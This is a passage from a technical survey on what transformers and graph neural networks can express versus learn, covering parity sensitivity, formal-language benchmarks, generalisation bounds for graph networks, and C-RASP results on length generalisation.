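Sensitivity matters because changing one bit of a long string barely moves an attention average, as in Hahn's earlier bound, and a network that computes parity has to magnify this change. Layer normalisation can do so if its constant ε is 0 and the entries of the vector it rescales are almost equal. Hahn and Rofin proved that if the weights stay within a fixed size, the average squared magnification must grow at least in proportion to the average sensitivity divided by √(n log n). For parity this means growth of almost √n, while for majority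 and FIRST the bound requires no growth.

This magnification is fragile. The entries of a vector are almost equal only if the weights are tuned to make them so, and a small random change to the weights makes them unequal again. The magnification then disappears, and the output stops depending on individual bits. Hahn and Rofin turned this into a theorem about a transformer with outputs of +1 and −1. Suppose one changes all its weights by a random step of any fixed size, however small. In the limit of long strings and then of small steps, the average squared change in the output is at least

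(average sensitivity)/n − L·e^(−Ω(d)),

where L is the number of layers and d the number of entries in each vector. The last term is negligible for wide networks. For parity, the bound is then almost 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority and FIRST, the bound tends to zero or below, so the theorem does not predict any fragility.

Transformers that compute parity are therefore isolated in weight space, and those with nearby weights fail on long strings. Chiang and Cholak had noticed this in their hand-built network, where small changes to one weight greatly increased the loss. For most other tasks, weights close to a perfect solution are nearly as good, so gradient descent only has to come near one.

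Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on each function, at fixed lengths from 4 to 30, and measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the output. For parity, this *sharpness* rose steadily with length. For the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. When they trained on parity at length 25, the loss fell to zero exactly when the sharpness jumped. They discarded runs that did not converge, so the measurements cover only successful runs. Those runs show that transformers can learn parity at a single modest length.

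The theorem concerns the limit of long strings, so it does not give the length at which parity becomes hard. It describes the shape of the loss but not the path training takes through it, so it does not prove that gradient descent must fail. It also covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether it extends to the decoders used in language models.

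Sensitivity explains why writing intermediate steps should help a transformer compute parity. Circuit classes cannot explain this, since parity is already in TC0. When a transformer writes the parity of the bits so far, each step depends only on the last result and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays constant. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to do this and found that sharpness was still low at lengths of around 300.

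### Random weights

Another way to study which functions are within reach is to look at what networks compute before training. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) count the strings with sensitivity 0, meaning those on which no single flip changes the answer. They prove that a transformer with randomly drawn weights and ε set to 0 has, with probability 1, at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such strings at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the number of entries in each vector and L is the number of layers. With 12 layers and 768 entries, the lower bound is about N²⁷.

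Parity and FIRST have no strings with sensitivity 0. The weights that make a transformer compute either function with a fixed margin at all lengths therefore have zero volume, and random initialisation misses them. Majority has exponentially many strings with sensitivity 0, so the theorem does not rule out a positive volume of weights for it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the volume is positive.

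Random transformers' bias towards insensitive functions comes from the architecture, not from most functions being insensitive. If a fair coin flip decides the answer for each string, a given string has sensitivity 0 with probability 2⁻ᴺ. There are 2ᴺ strings, so the expected number with sensitivity 0 is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. The functions that random transformers compute have many such strings.

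They call functions like parity and FIRST provably unlearnable, which is stronger than what they prove, because training can sometimes get close enough to a solution that has zero volume. For example, only one straight line passes exactly through a given set of points on it, but gradient descent can get as close to that line as needed. Hahn and Rofin's theorem shows that coming close is not good enough for parity, but it seems to be good enough for FIRST at practical lengths. When Kövér and colleagues trained transformers, the networks learned majority reliably and FIRST at moderate lengths, but not parity. Average sensitivity, which groups FIRST with the easy functions, matched these results better than the zero-volume theorem, which groups FIRST with parity.

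### Training on formal languages

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues tested a wider range of functions in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024). Their benchmark, FLaRe, contains 18 formal languages, from FIRST and parity to binary multiplication. They trained simple recurrent networks (RNNs), LSTMs and transformers to decide whether a string belongs to a language, which is the task the theorems are about. All the networks had five layers and about 64,000 weights. They learned from 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and were tested on strings of up to 500.

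To make the task harder, Butoi and colleagues created half of the candidate non-members by making a few random edits to a string from the language. The table gives their mean and best accuracies, in percent, for seven of the languages. The mean is over ten runs in which they tuned training on strings of up to 40 symbols. The best is the highest of 40 runs in which they tuned on strings of up to 80 symbols, and it comes closer to measuring what training can find at all.

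| Language | Transformer, mean | RNN, mean | LSTM, mean | Transformer, best | RNN, best | LSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 98 | 80 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First and last symbols match | 99 | 60 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Majority | 97 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Parity | 56 | 71 | 90 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Repetitions of 01 | 72 | 97 | 97 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Nested brackets, depth up to 3 | 70 | 95 | 91 | 82 | 100 | 98 |
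| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 69 | 100 | 98 | 88 | 100 | 100 |

The transformer had the highest mean accuracy on only three of the 18 languages, the first three in the table. Its best runs beat those of both recurrent networks only on binary multiplication, and only very slightly. On most of the other languages, the RNN and the LSTM were clearly better. The architectures ranked similarly on mean and best accuracy.

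The TC0 bound cannot explain these results, because it rules out none of the 18 languages. Nested brackets of limited depth are the clearest case, because Yao and colleagues had constructed transformers that handle them. The transformers in FLaRe reached 82% at best, and they did worst on incorrect strings that were one or two edits away from a correct one.

Butoi and colleagues point out that sensitivity explains part of the pattern, since transformers did well on FIRST and badly on parity. But average sensitivity does not explain the result on the language of repetitions of 01, which a two-state machine can check. At length 40, only one string belongs to this language, so almost every string has sensitivity 0, and the average is below one in ten billion. By this measure it should be one of the easiest languages, yet the transformer's mean accuracy was 72%. The average covers all strings,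 but about half of the test strings belong to the language, and flipping any bit of those changes the answer. To be useful for prediction, sensitivity would have to be measured on the strings the network actually receives.

These results depend on the task setup. In earlier experiments by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, networks had to output an answer instead of judging a whole string. Transformers struggled to match the first and last symbols and recurrent networks excelled, the opposite of the result in FLaRe. Extra training objectives also changed some results, but none helped consistently. Training the RNN to predict which symbols could come next was crucial for the first-and-last-symbol language, while training the LSTM to model the strings lowered its accuracy on parity. Low scores in FLaRe can also mean that a network learned a rule that works only for short strings, because the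 test strings were up to 12 times as long as those in training.

### A negative result about majority

Majority is the easiest of the standard examples both in theory, since a single threshold unit computes it, and in experiments. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this. According to its theorem, a transformer's average squared error on majority is still close to 1 after any polynomial number of gradient steps, and 1 is the error of a network that always answers 0.

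The theorem is about a different problem, computing the majority of k hidden bits out of d, where k grows in proportion to d, so training has to find out which bits matter. It uses a simplified transformer, although the argument is meant to cover any differentiable model. It also replaces the true gradient with the average over all hidden sets whenever the two differ by more than a small amount, which removes the information about the hidden set. Chen and colleagues justify this by adapting the argument about hidden parities to show that such deviations are rare.

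The proof treats the product of two different hidden functions as a fair coin flip, which is correct for parities but not for majorities that share bits. For example, the majority of bits 1, 2 and 3 agrees with the majority of bits 2, 3 and 4 on ¾ of all strings. If bits 2 and 3 are equal, which happens half the time, both majorities equal that shared value. If they differ, the majorities equal bits 1 and 4, which agree half the time. Hidden majorities can therefore be strongly correlated, and a gradient can contain information about many of them at once.

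The theorem's conclusion is also false. Suppose half of the bits are hidden. For large d, the majority of all d bits agrees with the majority of the hidden bits on about 75% of strings. A model that ignores the training data and outputs +½ or −½ to match the majority of all d bits therefore has an average squared error of about 0.75, well below the theorem's lower bound.

Trained transformers do not show the claimed failure on ordinary majority, where every bit is counted. In FLaRe, they averaged 97% accuracy on strings far longer than those in training, and Kövér and colleagues found that they learn majority reliably. Hidden majorities may still be harder to learn than ordinary ones, but this theorem does not prove it.

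### Weights set by hand and weights found by training

If an architecture can represent an algorithm, we can sometimes write down weights that implement it and compare them with the weights training produces. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) does this for graph attention networks on three textbook algorithms. The networks run one round of message passing for each step of an algorithm. Breadth-first search (BFS) explores a graph outwards from a starting node, visiting all neighbours at once. Depth-first search (DFS) follows one branch until it can go no further, then backtracks. Bellman-Ford finds shortest paths by repeatedly checking whether a route through a neighbour is shorter than the best one so far.

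A network with about 500 hand-set weights can run Bellman-Ford exactly. It stores four numbers at each node: the distance from the start, whether the search has reached the node, the previous node on the path, and the node's own number. Attention picks the neighbour that gives the shortest total distance, and the network then updates the four numbers.

Training found solutions much less exact than those the networks can represent. The table shows mean accuracy (%) on graphs larger than those used in training. Some networks also learned to predict the algorithm's intermediate steps, while others learned only from its inputs and outputs.

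| Training data | BFS | Bellman-Ford | DFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| With intermediate steps | 94.8 | 86.6 | 11.8 |
| Without intermediate steps | 98.7 | 90.1 | 16.5 |

Training on the algorithm's intermediate steps did not help, even though they show how the algorithm works. Networks trained on them predicted the first few steps well and later ones badly. The attention pattern of the trained Bellman-Ford network also resembled the algorithm only at the start. So a network can score 87% or 90% without running the algorithm that its architecture could represent exactly.

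Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that gradient descent is best at learning shallow, parallel algorithms. Breadth-first search (BFS) is one of these, while most complexity theorists believe that depth-first search (DFS) is inherently sequential. The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations. Accuracy on BFS was still 92.9% when they made its steps as sequential as those of DFS, and accuracy on DFS stayed at 11.7% when they simplified its steps.

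Saldyt and Kambhampati give hand-set weights for BFS and Bellman-Ford but not for DFS, so the poor result for DFS could mean either that training failed to find the algorithm or that the network cannot represent it for graphs of every size. On graphs of the sizes used in training, networks reached about 99% on all three algorithms. The gap between what a network can represent and what it learns is therefore better documented for Bellman-Ford, where the weights are known and training came close without finding them.

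Training very small networks makes this gap easier to see. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks the same size as the hand-set one from 1,024 random starting points. On Bellman-Ford, the runs averaged 39% accuracy and the best reached 59%. Changing the architecture to make the hand-set solution easier to express raised the average to 74% and the best to 89%, but no run matched the hand-set weights. The change hardly affected the best result of the larger networks, so extra weights seem to make up for a less suitable architecture.

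Starting from the right weights did not guarantee a good result. When Saldyt and Kambhampati set the weights by hand and then continued training, average accuracy fell to about 81% for one algorithm and 82% for the other. The outcome depended heavily on the order of the training examples, and some runs stayed at or near 100%. Plots of the loss suggest a reason. Unlike the hand-set BFS solution, the trained one lies in a wide, flat region where small changes to the weights do little harm.

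## Whether more expressive networks generalise better

The last premise of the argument is that the function training finds also works on new inputs. There is reason to doubt this for more expressive architectures, because the classical principle is that a larger class of functions needs more data. For graph networks, the Weisfeiler-Leman tests let us measure the size of the class by the number of ways it can label a set of graphs.

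### Shattering graphs

A class of functions *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of giving them yes/no labels, some function in the class produces those labels. The class's *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. A single threshold unit on two bits has VC dimension 3. It can label (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) in all eight ways, but it cannot shatter all four inputs because it cannot compute XOR.

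For a network with VC dimension v trained on m examples, VC theory guarantees that the error on new inputs from the same source exceeds the training error by at most roughly √(v/m). This guarantee is useless if v is as large as m.

Morris, Geerts and colleagues (2023) proved in *WL meet VC* that the VC dimension of message-passing networks with L layers, on graphs up to a given size, equals the number of graphs that L rounds of 1-WL can tell apart. If two graphs have the same colour counts, every network gives them the same output, so no shattered set can contain both. Conversely, a wide enough network can compute the 1-WL colours of all the distinguishable graphs, and its readout can assign any label to each combination of colour counts.

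For example, there are 11 different graphs with four nodes and no features. No two of them have the same list of neighbour counts, so one round of 1-WL separates them all. A wide enough one-layer network can therefore label them in all 2,048 ways, so the VC dimension on these graphs is 11. An architecture with perfect separation power can shatter all 156 graphs with six nodes, but message-passing networks cannot, because they give the two triangles and the ring the same output. The theorem extends to k-WL, so a higher level of the hierarchy means a higher VC dimension.

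If graphs can have any size, the VC dimension is infinite, even for networks with two layers and two numbers per node. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (Daniëls and Geerts, 2024) shows that one layer and a single weight are enough. But results like these depend on extreme inputs and precision. To shatter b graphs, Morris and colleagues' small networks need weights with about b bits and graphs with about 2ᵇ nodes, or about a billion nodes when b = 30.

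Morris and colleagues also trained networks on 90% of the graphs in each of six datasets and tested them on the rest. The table shows results for three of the datasets. "Separated" is the number of different colour counts that 1-WL finds in the whole dataset after as many rounds as the network has layers. Accuracies are in percent, and the gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

| Dataset | Layers | Separated | Training | Test | Gap |
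|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0 | 2,819 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 1.5 |
| Mutagenicity | 1 | 3,624 | 90.9 | 82.0 | 8.9 |
| Mutagenicity | 3 | 4,317 | 99.4 | 82.8 | 16.6 |
| ENZYMES | 0 | 385 | 40.7 | 33.7 | 7.0 |
| ENZYMES | 1 | 595 | 66.7 | 52.3 | 14.4 |
| ENZYMES | 3 | 595 | 98.0 | 58.7 | 39.3 |
| MCF-7 | 0 | 11,533 | 91.7 | 91.9 | −0.2 |
| MCF-7 | 1 | 25,417 | 91.8 | 91.9 | −0.1 |
| MCF-7 | 3 | 27,048 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 0.0 |

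On Mutagenicity, a collection of molecules, the gap grows with the number of separated graphs, and both level off after three layers. The other two datasets fit the theory less well. On ENZYMES, the number of separated graphs stops rising after one round, but the gap then almost triples. On MCF-7, the number more than doubles while the gap stays at zero, because the deeper networks hardly fit the training data any better.

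A larger gap also doesn't mean worse performance. On Mutagenicity the gap rose by 15 points while test accuracy rose by 7. Choosing the network with the smallest gap would mean choosing the one with no layers, which ignores the chemical bonds. Width has a similar effect. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of values per node from 4 to 1,024 in five-layer networks, the gap on ENZYMES grew from about 6 points to about 45, but test accuracy rose from 25% to 54%. The number of graphs that 1-WL separates was the same at every width.

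The VC bound gives no guarantee of generalisation on Mutagenicity, because the training set contains about 3,900 molecules, fewer than the 4,317 graphs that a wide enough network can shatter. The networks still classified about 83% of new molecules correctly. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that VC bounds do not explain how networks with more weights than training examples generalise.

### Counting colours in the training set

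*Rademacher complexity* depends on the actual training set, whereas VC dimension depends on the worst possible set of graphs. It measures how well a class of functions with outputs between −1 and 1 can match random labels of +1 or −1 on the training graphs. For each labelling, a function's match is the average product of its outputs and the labels, and the best match is the highest value any function in the class achieves. The complexity is the average of this best match over all labellings. It is 1 for a class that can fit any labels and 0 for a class with only one function.

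In *Rademacher Meets Colors*, Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025) proved that the Rademacher complexity is at most √(p/m), where m is the number of training graphs and p is the number of groups into which 1-WL divides them. Suppose that each group contains m/p graphs. A network must give the same output to every graph in a group, so how well it fits the group's random labels depends only on their sum, which is typically around √(m/p) because most of the labels cancel out. Adding up the p groups gives √(pm), and dividing by m gives √(p/m). For 1,000 graphs in ten groups, the bound is 0.1. If every graph is in its own group, the bound is 1, the highest possible value.

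The proof works for any architecture and any colouring test that limits its separation power. The complexity is also stable, since replacing ten of the 1,000 graphs changes it by at most 0.02. A finer test produces at least as many groups, so the bound never falls as expressivity increases. Carrasco and colleagues conclude that greater expressivity worsens generalisation.

But their result, like most on this question, is an upper bound on error, so a network with a bound of 1 may still do better on new graphs than one with a bound of 0.1. Carrasco and colleagues left experiments to future work. The bound would also hardly distinguish between architectures on most standard benchmarks, because 1-WL already identifies nearly every graph in them and a more expressive test can add few groups.

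Neither VC dimension nor the number of groups depends on the labels, which is a serious weakness. *Graph Representational Learning* reports training a message-passing network on three molecular datasets with some or all of the training labels replaced by random ones. When every label was random, the network still reached 99% training accuracy, but its test accuracy fell to chance. The graphs and architecture had not changed, so any measure that ignores the labels gives the same bound for the true and random labels.

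### Memorising without a rule

A small example shows how a network can separate every training graph and learn nothing useful. Each graph consists of a chain of nodes and, unconnected to it, either two triangles or a six-node ring. The label is "yes" for triangles, and a coin flip decides which version each graph gets. Suppose these are the training graphs:

| Chain length | Rest of the graph | Label |
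|---|---|---|
| 2 | two triangles | yes |
| 3 | ring | no |
| 4 | ring | no |
| 5 | two triangles | yes |

The four graphs have different numbers of nodes, so 1-WL separates them all. A message-passing network can therefore fit the labels perfectly by memorising which sizes go with "yes". If a new graph has a chain of six nodes, the network gives the same answer whether the rest is a ring or two triangles, so it is right half the time. More training data would not help. If each node also had a feature that recorded whether it is in a triangle, a single rule would work for every chain length.

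Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, proved that such cases exist for graphs of every size from ten nodes up, and ran experiments on sets of 1,000 graphs. 1-WL can separate all the graphs in each set, but message-passing networks scored only 48% to 49% on new graphs. Networks whose starting features recorded whether each node lies in a chosen pattern scored 100%.

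### Margins

The extra information helped in these cases because it moved the two classes apart. To measure this, Franks and colleagues describe each graph by a vector of its colour counts, scaled to length one, and separate the classes with a linear classifier. The *margin* λ is half the distance between the regions occupied by the two classes. They proved that the VC dimension of classifiers with margin λ is proportional to 1/λ², however many colours there are. The number of corrections in perceptron training is also limited by 1/λ². Doubling the margin therefore cuts the VC dimension to a quarter, even if a more expressive test is needed to do so.

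The ability to distinguish more graphs can widen or narrow the margin between classes. 1-WL gives the same vector to a graph of two separate triangles and a six-node ring, so the distance between them is 0. If the starting colours mark the nodes that lie in triangles, the vectors become perpendicular and the distance is √2, the largest possible between count vectors of unit length.

A more expressive test can also shrink the margin. Suppose two graphs each have four red nodes, and one also has four blue nodes while the other has four green ones. Their scaled vectors are a distance of 1 apart. If a more expressive test splits the blue nodes into two equal groups and does the same to the green ones, the red nodes make up a larger part of both scaled vectors. The distance then falls to 0.82, and 1/λ² grows by half.

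Franks and colleagues studied another measure of similarity, which adds up the smaller of the two graphs' counts for each colour. Under this measure, splitting colours never makes two graphs more similar. For example, a graph with five red nodes and a graph with four have a similarity of four. If a finer test splits red into dark and light, giving the first graph one dark and four light nodes and the second three dark and one light, their similarity falls to two.

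But a more expressive network can also move graphs with the same label further apart. Franks and colleagues proved that the margin still grows if the smallest increase in squared distance between graphs with different labels is larger than the largest increase between graphs with the same label.

In one of their experiments, the task was to predict the number of four-node rings in random graphs with 20 nodes. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of linear classifiers that use 1-WL colours with and without a starting colour that marks the nodes in these rings.

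| Chance of each edge | Test accuracy, 1-WL | Test accuracy, with ring marks | Margin, with ring marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.3 | 99.9 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 46.8 | 98.2 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 78.9 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 0.002 |

Without the marks, the classifier could not separate the classes in any of the four training sets. With them, it fitted all four perfectly, but test accuracy fell sharply as the margin shrank. The margin is probably not the only cause, because a graph with many edges can contain dozens of these rings, so the number of possible answers grows while the number of examples per answer falls.

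On real datasets the margin was a less reliable guide. On the PROTEINS dataset, marking rings or fully connected groups lowered the margin from 0.090 to between 0.047 and 0.078. As the theory suggests, the gap between training and test accuracy grew, from 12 points to more than 22, and test accuracy fell from 68.1% to at most 65.3%. On ENZYMES, however, marking triangles and rings of four lowered the margin slightly, from 0.023 to 0.020, but raised test accuracy from 34.1% to 40.6%.

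Message-passing networks did better with the marks on all five real datasets, including PROTEINS. The upper bound does not cover these networks, because it assumes a linear classifier. Franks and colleagues proved that gradient descent with very small steps leads to the largest margin in message-passing networks without nonlinear functions, but whether this holds for ordinary networks is an open question.

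### Power beyond what the task needs

The margin results do not show how much expressivity a task needs. *Graph Representational Learning* addresses this with a family of distances between graphs. Each is the tree mover's distance, calculated after adding extra information to the nodes, such as the number of triangles and four-node cycles that contain each node. Each choice of extra information corresponds to a level of expressivity.

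The theory assumes that graphs close together under one of these distances tend to have the same label. If ξ is the distance from the most isolated test graph to its nearest training graph, then, with high probability,

test error ≤ training error + complexity term + C·ξ,

where C limits how fast the chance of each label changes with distance. The training error here also counts answers that are right by too small a margin. The complexity term grows with the size of the network and its weights and shrinks with the number of training graphs.

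Now suppose that the labels depend on rings of up to four nodes. The bound uses the matching distance for a network that receives counts of these rings. It uses the same distance for a network that receives only triangle counts, but that network may be unable to fit the training labels, which would make its training error high. If a network also receives counts of longer rings, the bound has to use a distance that includes them. Additional features can only increase the distance between graphs, so two graphs that agree on everything relevant to the label may now be far apart because one has more rings of seven nodes. Expressivity therefore doesn't affect ξ until it exceeds what the task needs, and beyond that point it can increase ξ and make the bound worse.

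In one experiment, networks were trained to predict whether a random graph of 35 to 55 nodes had more rings of three and four nodes than the median graph. All of them fitted more than 99% of the training graphs. The table lists them from least to most expressive.

| Network | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Message passing | 84.9 |
| With counts of triangles | 86.6 |
| With counts of rings up to 4 nodes | 97.9 |
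| With counts of rings up to 7 nodes | 96.6 |
| Subgraph network | 86.2 |
| Local 2-GNN | 85.4 |
| Local folklore 2-GNN | 84.5 |

The network with exactly the right counts did best, as the theory suggests, but adding unnecessary counts of longer rings worsened the result by only 1.3 points. The last three networks are more expressive than the best network, yet they did about as well as plain message passing. They had to learn to count rings from the examples, while the best network received the counts as input. Much of the difference may therefore come from how easily training finds the relevant feature, rather than from excess expressive power.

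On the real datasets, accuracy fell as test graphs became more distant from the training set, and the calculated bound rose with the measured error. But the bound's values were around 10⁴, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Older bounds of the same type can reach 10¹⁶. *Graph Representational Learning* presents its bounds as qualitative guidelines, and notes that the relevant distance is often unknown and can take a lot of computation to calculate.

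### Learning algorithms that work on larger graphs

These bounds do not show whether a network trained on small graphs will work on larger ones. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a finite training set guarantees a small error on graphs of every size. Some measure of distance must place every possible input close to one of a finite number of example graphs. By this measure, the function to be learned must not change faster than a known rate as the input changes. The architecture must also be able to approximate that function while keeping a limit on its own rate of change, calculated from the weights, at or below the known rate. Training adds a penalty whenever the network's calculated limit exceeds that rate.

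The proof compares any input x with the nearest training example x′. If f is the network and f* the target, then

|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f*(x′)| + |f*(x′) − f*(x)|.

A network's error at a new input x is at most the sum of three terms: how much the network's output changes between x and a nearby training input x′, the network's error at x′, and how much the target function changes between x′ and x. A penalty on how fast the network's output changes keeps the first term small, a good fit to the training data keeps the second small, and the third is small if the target changes slowly. For example, if both functions change by at most 2 per unit of distance, x′ is within 0.01 of x, and the error at x′ is 0.01, then the error at x is at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05.

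Networks that combine neighbours by taking the mean, minimum or maximum can meet these conditions on some tasks. One is PageRank, which scores web pages by the links between them. Each round of message passing multiplies the remaining error by a fixed factor, and with the common factor of 0.85, 29 rounds bring it below 1% on a graph of any size. Another is running a fixed number of steps of the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm, which a network that takes minimums can do exactly. The knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, also qualifies when the number of items is bounded, because it can be rewritten as a shortest-path problem.

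Sums do not meet the guarantee's conditions if nodes can have any number of neighbours. A network that sums can count a node's neighbours, and this count has no upper limit. If the count can change by only a limited amount per unit of distance between graphs, graphs with very different counts must be far apart, so no finite set of examples comes close to them all. The same problem affects any architecture that can compute everything 1-WL can on such graphs. Summing lets GIN distinguish more graphs than averaging networks can, but it also means the guarantee does not cover GIN. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so networks that sum may still learn such functions.

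A network that is not expressive enough for a task cannot learn it. For example, a message-passing network cannot compute shortest paths from a given node unless that node is marked as the start. Wittig and colleagues trained networks with and without this mark to carry out the first two or three steps of Bellman-Ford, and tested them on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes. The networks with the mark had an error score of 0.003 to 0.004 at every reported size, while those without it scored between 0.82 and 0.99.

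For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues constructed a training set of only K + 1 graphs, all simple paths, for learning K steps. They also penalised the sizes of the network's weights. If the training loss is within ε of its minimum, for ε below ½, the network estimates every K-step distance x to within ε(x + 1). With their penalty, the error score stayed at about 0.003 for all graph sizes from 64 to 1,024 nodes. A standard penalty on the absolute values of the weights gave 0.005 to 0.006, and one on their squares gave 0.013 to 0.037, with large differences between runs.

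Saldyt and Kambhampati's trained networks did worse on Bellman-Ford, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Wittig and colleagues used an architecture that takes minimums, as the algorithm does, and required only two or three steps. Their theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will make the training loss small enough. The edge weights in the training graphs and the strength of the penalty must also grow exponentially with the number of steps.

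## Bounds built to predict what is learned: length generalisation

Wittig and colleagues' guarantee concerns graph networks that work on graphs of every size. For text, the corresponding question is which tasks a transformer can learn from short inputs and then perform on longer ones. The TC0 bound is not enough to settle this, because parity, copying a string and adding two numbers are all in TC0, yet transformers trained on short examples often fail on longer ones. A solution exists at each length, but longer inputs may need larger weights, finer precision or more layers. Some researchers have therefore defined a smaller class of functions, those for which one solution of limited complexity works at every length. They have tested whether membership in this class predicts which tasks trained transformers can perform on longer inputs.

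### Programs that mirror a transformer

These bounds use a small programming language to describe the class of functions. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward network does. For example, it can multiply the position numbers of "hello" by 3, which turns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 into 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. For each position, a select-aggregate operation chooses a set of positions and combines their values, as an attention head does. The match is close enough that *Tracr* (2023), a compiler, can translate RASP programs into transformer weights.

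RASP programs can solve tasks that transformers do not reliably learn, partly because the programs can compare position numbers freely. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) restricted RASP to a version called RASP-L and conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that short RASP-L programs solve. Experiments supported the conjecture, but RASP-L had no full formal definition, which made it hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program.

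In C-RASP, or counting RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, a program computes yes/no values and whole numbers at each position i of a string. It can check which symbol is at i, count the positions up to i where a given yes/no value is "yes", add and subtract counts, and compare two counts. An extended version can also check whether i belongs to a repeating pattern of positions, such as the even ones, and look back a small fixed distance. The program accepts the string if the last yes/no value it computes is "yes" at the string's final position.

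Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, give a program that checks whether a string of a's and b's contains "ab" anywhere. In words, it is:

1. before(i) = the number of a's at position i − 1
2. ends(i) = "yes" if position i holds a b and before(i) is at least 1
3. found(i) = the number of positions up to i where ends is "yes"
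4. accept(i) = "yes" if found(i) is at least 1

On the string baaba, it computes these values:

| | b | a | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ends | no | no | no | yes | no |
| found | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| accept | no | no | no | yes | yes |

A transformer can run such a program because an attention head that gives all positions equal weight computes the fraction of positions with some property. Fractions with the same denominator have the same order as their counts, so the feed-forward network can compare the counts by comparing the fractions. The program is the same for every input length.

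### What counting cannot do

Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program, even with the positional operations, can always tell whether a lamp is on at the end of a text made up of the words "on", "off" and "wait". The answer depends on the last word other than "wait". A program could find that word by looking for the first position where the number of "on"s and "off"s so far equals the final total, but C-RASP can compare two counts only at the same position. Looking back a fixed distance also fails, because any number of "wait"s can follow the last "on" or "off".

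The total counts of "on" and "off" presses are not enough to determine the lamp's final state. The sequences "on, on, off" and "on, off, on" both contain two "on" presses and one "off" press, but the lamp ends up off after the first and on after the second. The task becomes easy if every press has to change the lamp's state, because a lamp that starts off is then on exactly when there have been more "on" than "off" presses.

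Copying fails for a different reason. A program has a fixed number of counts, and each count on a text of length N takes only about log₂N bits. The second half of the text can therefore use at most a fixed multiple of log N bits from the first half, but copying an arbitrary bit string requires all of its bits. For the same reason, no program can add numbers of arbitrary length. Copying is possible if no symbol repeats, because each symbol then has only one possible successor.

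Parity is also outside C-RASP, although Kozachinskiy and Steifer's transformer computes it at every length. This transformer uses position numbers that grow without limit, and the learner in the theorem below penalises large position vectors.

### The guarantee and its idealised learner

Huang and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program computes a function, with or without the positional operations, then an idealised learner will eventually generalise to longer inputs. For each n, this learner chooses a transformer for inputs of up to n symbols, under the following assumptions:

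- The learner receives the correct output for every input of up to n/2 symbols, and the transformer it chooses must fit all of them perfectly.
- Among the transformers that do so, it chooses one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the sizes of the weights, and a penalty on attention that depends on position alone. Width does not count.
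- Position vectors can affect the computation only through the distances between positions, so the same algorithm runs wherever the text starts.
- The transformers multiply their attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, as Chiang and Cholak did, and have no layer normalisation.

The theorem guarantees a length N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, the transformer chosen using training inputs of up to n/2 symbols is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols. The proof works for any training length that keeps growing with n, so the factor of two is not essential.

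The proof relies on a limit on the score leaving only finitely many different algorithms, even though it allows infinitely many transformers. In the "ab" task, for example, a wrong algorithm might accept a string only if it contains "ab" at least once but fewer than 30 times. It gives the right answer on every string of up to 59 symbols, and the learner rules it out when the training strings reach length 60. Every wrong algorithm first fails at some length, and because there are finitely many of them, only correct ones remain once the training strings reach the greatest of these lengths.

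The theorem is weaker for functions outside the class. It shows that the learner cannot generalise while its complexity score stays bounded, but not that the learner must fail at double the training length. Huang and colleagues can prove failure only if the test length may grow arbitrarily fast relative to the training length. Experiments are needed to determine whether gradient descent on a sample of short strings behaves like this learner.

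### Tests on formal languages

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths of up to 150. They used 17 regular languages, found C-RASP programs for 13 of them, and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs on the 13 and failed on the four. Results on eight algorithmic tasks also matched the predictions from C-RASP. For example, the transformers generalised when copying strings without repeated symbols but not when copying strings with them. Circuit classes predicted the results on the regular languages much less well.

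Finding programs by hand limits how many languages one can test. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) removes this obstacle with an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program without positional operations. The algorithm can give different answers for languages that look almost alike, such as the strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa and the strings made of the blocks ab and aabb.

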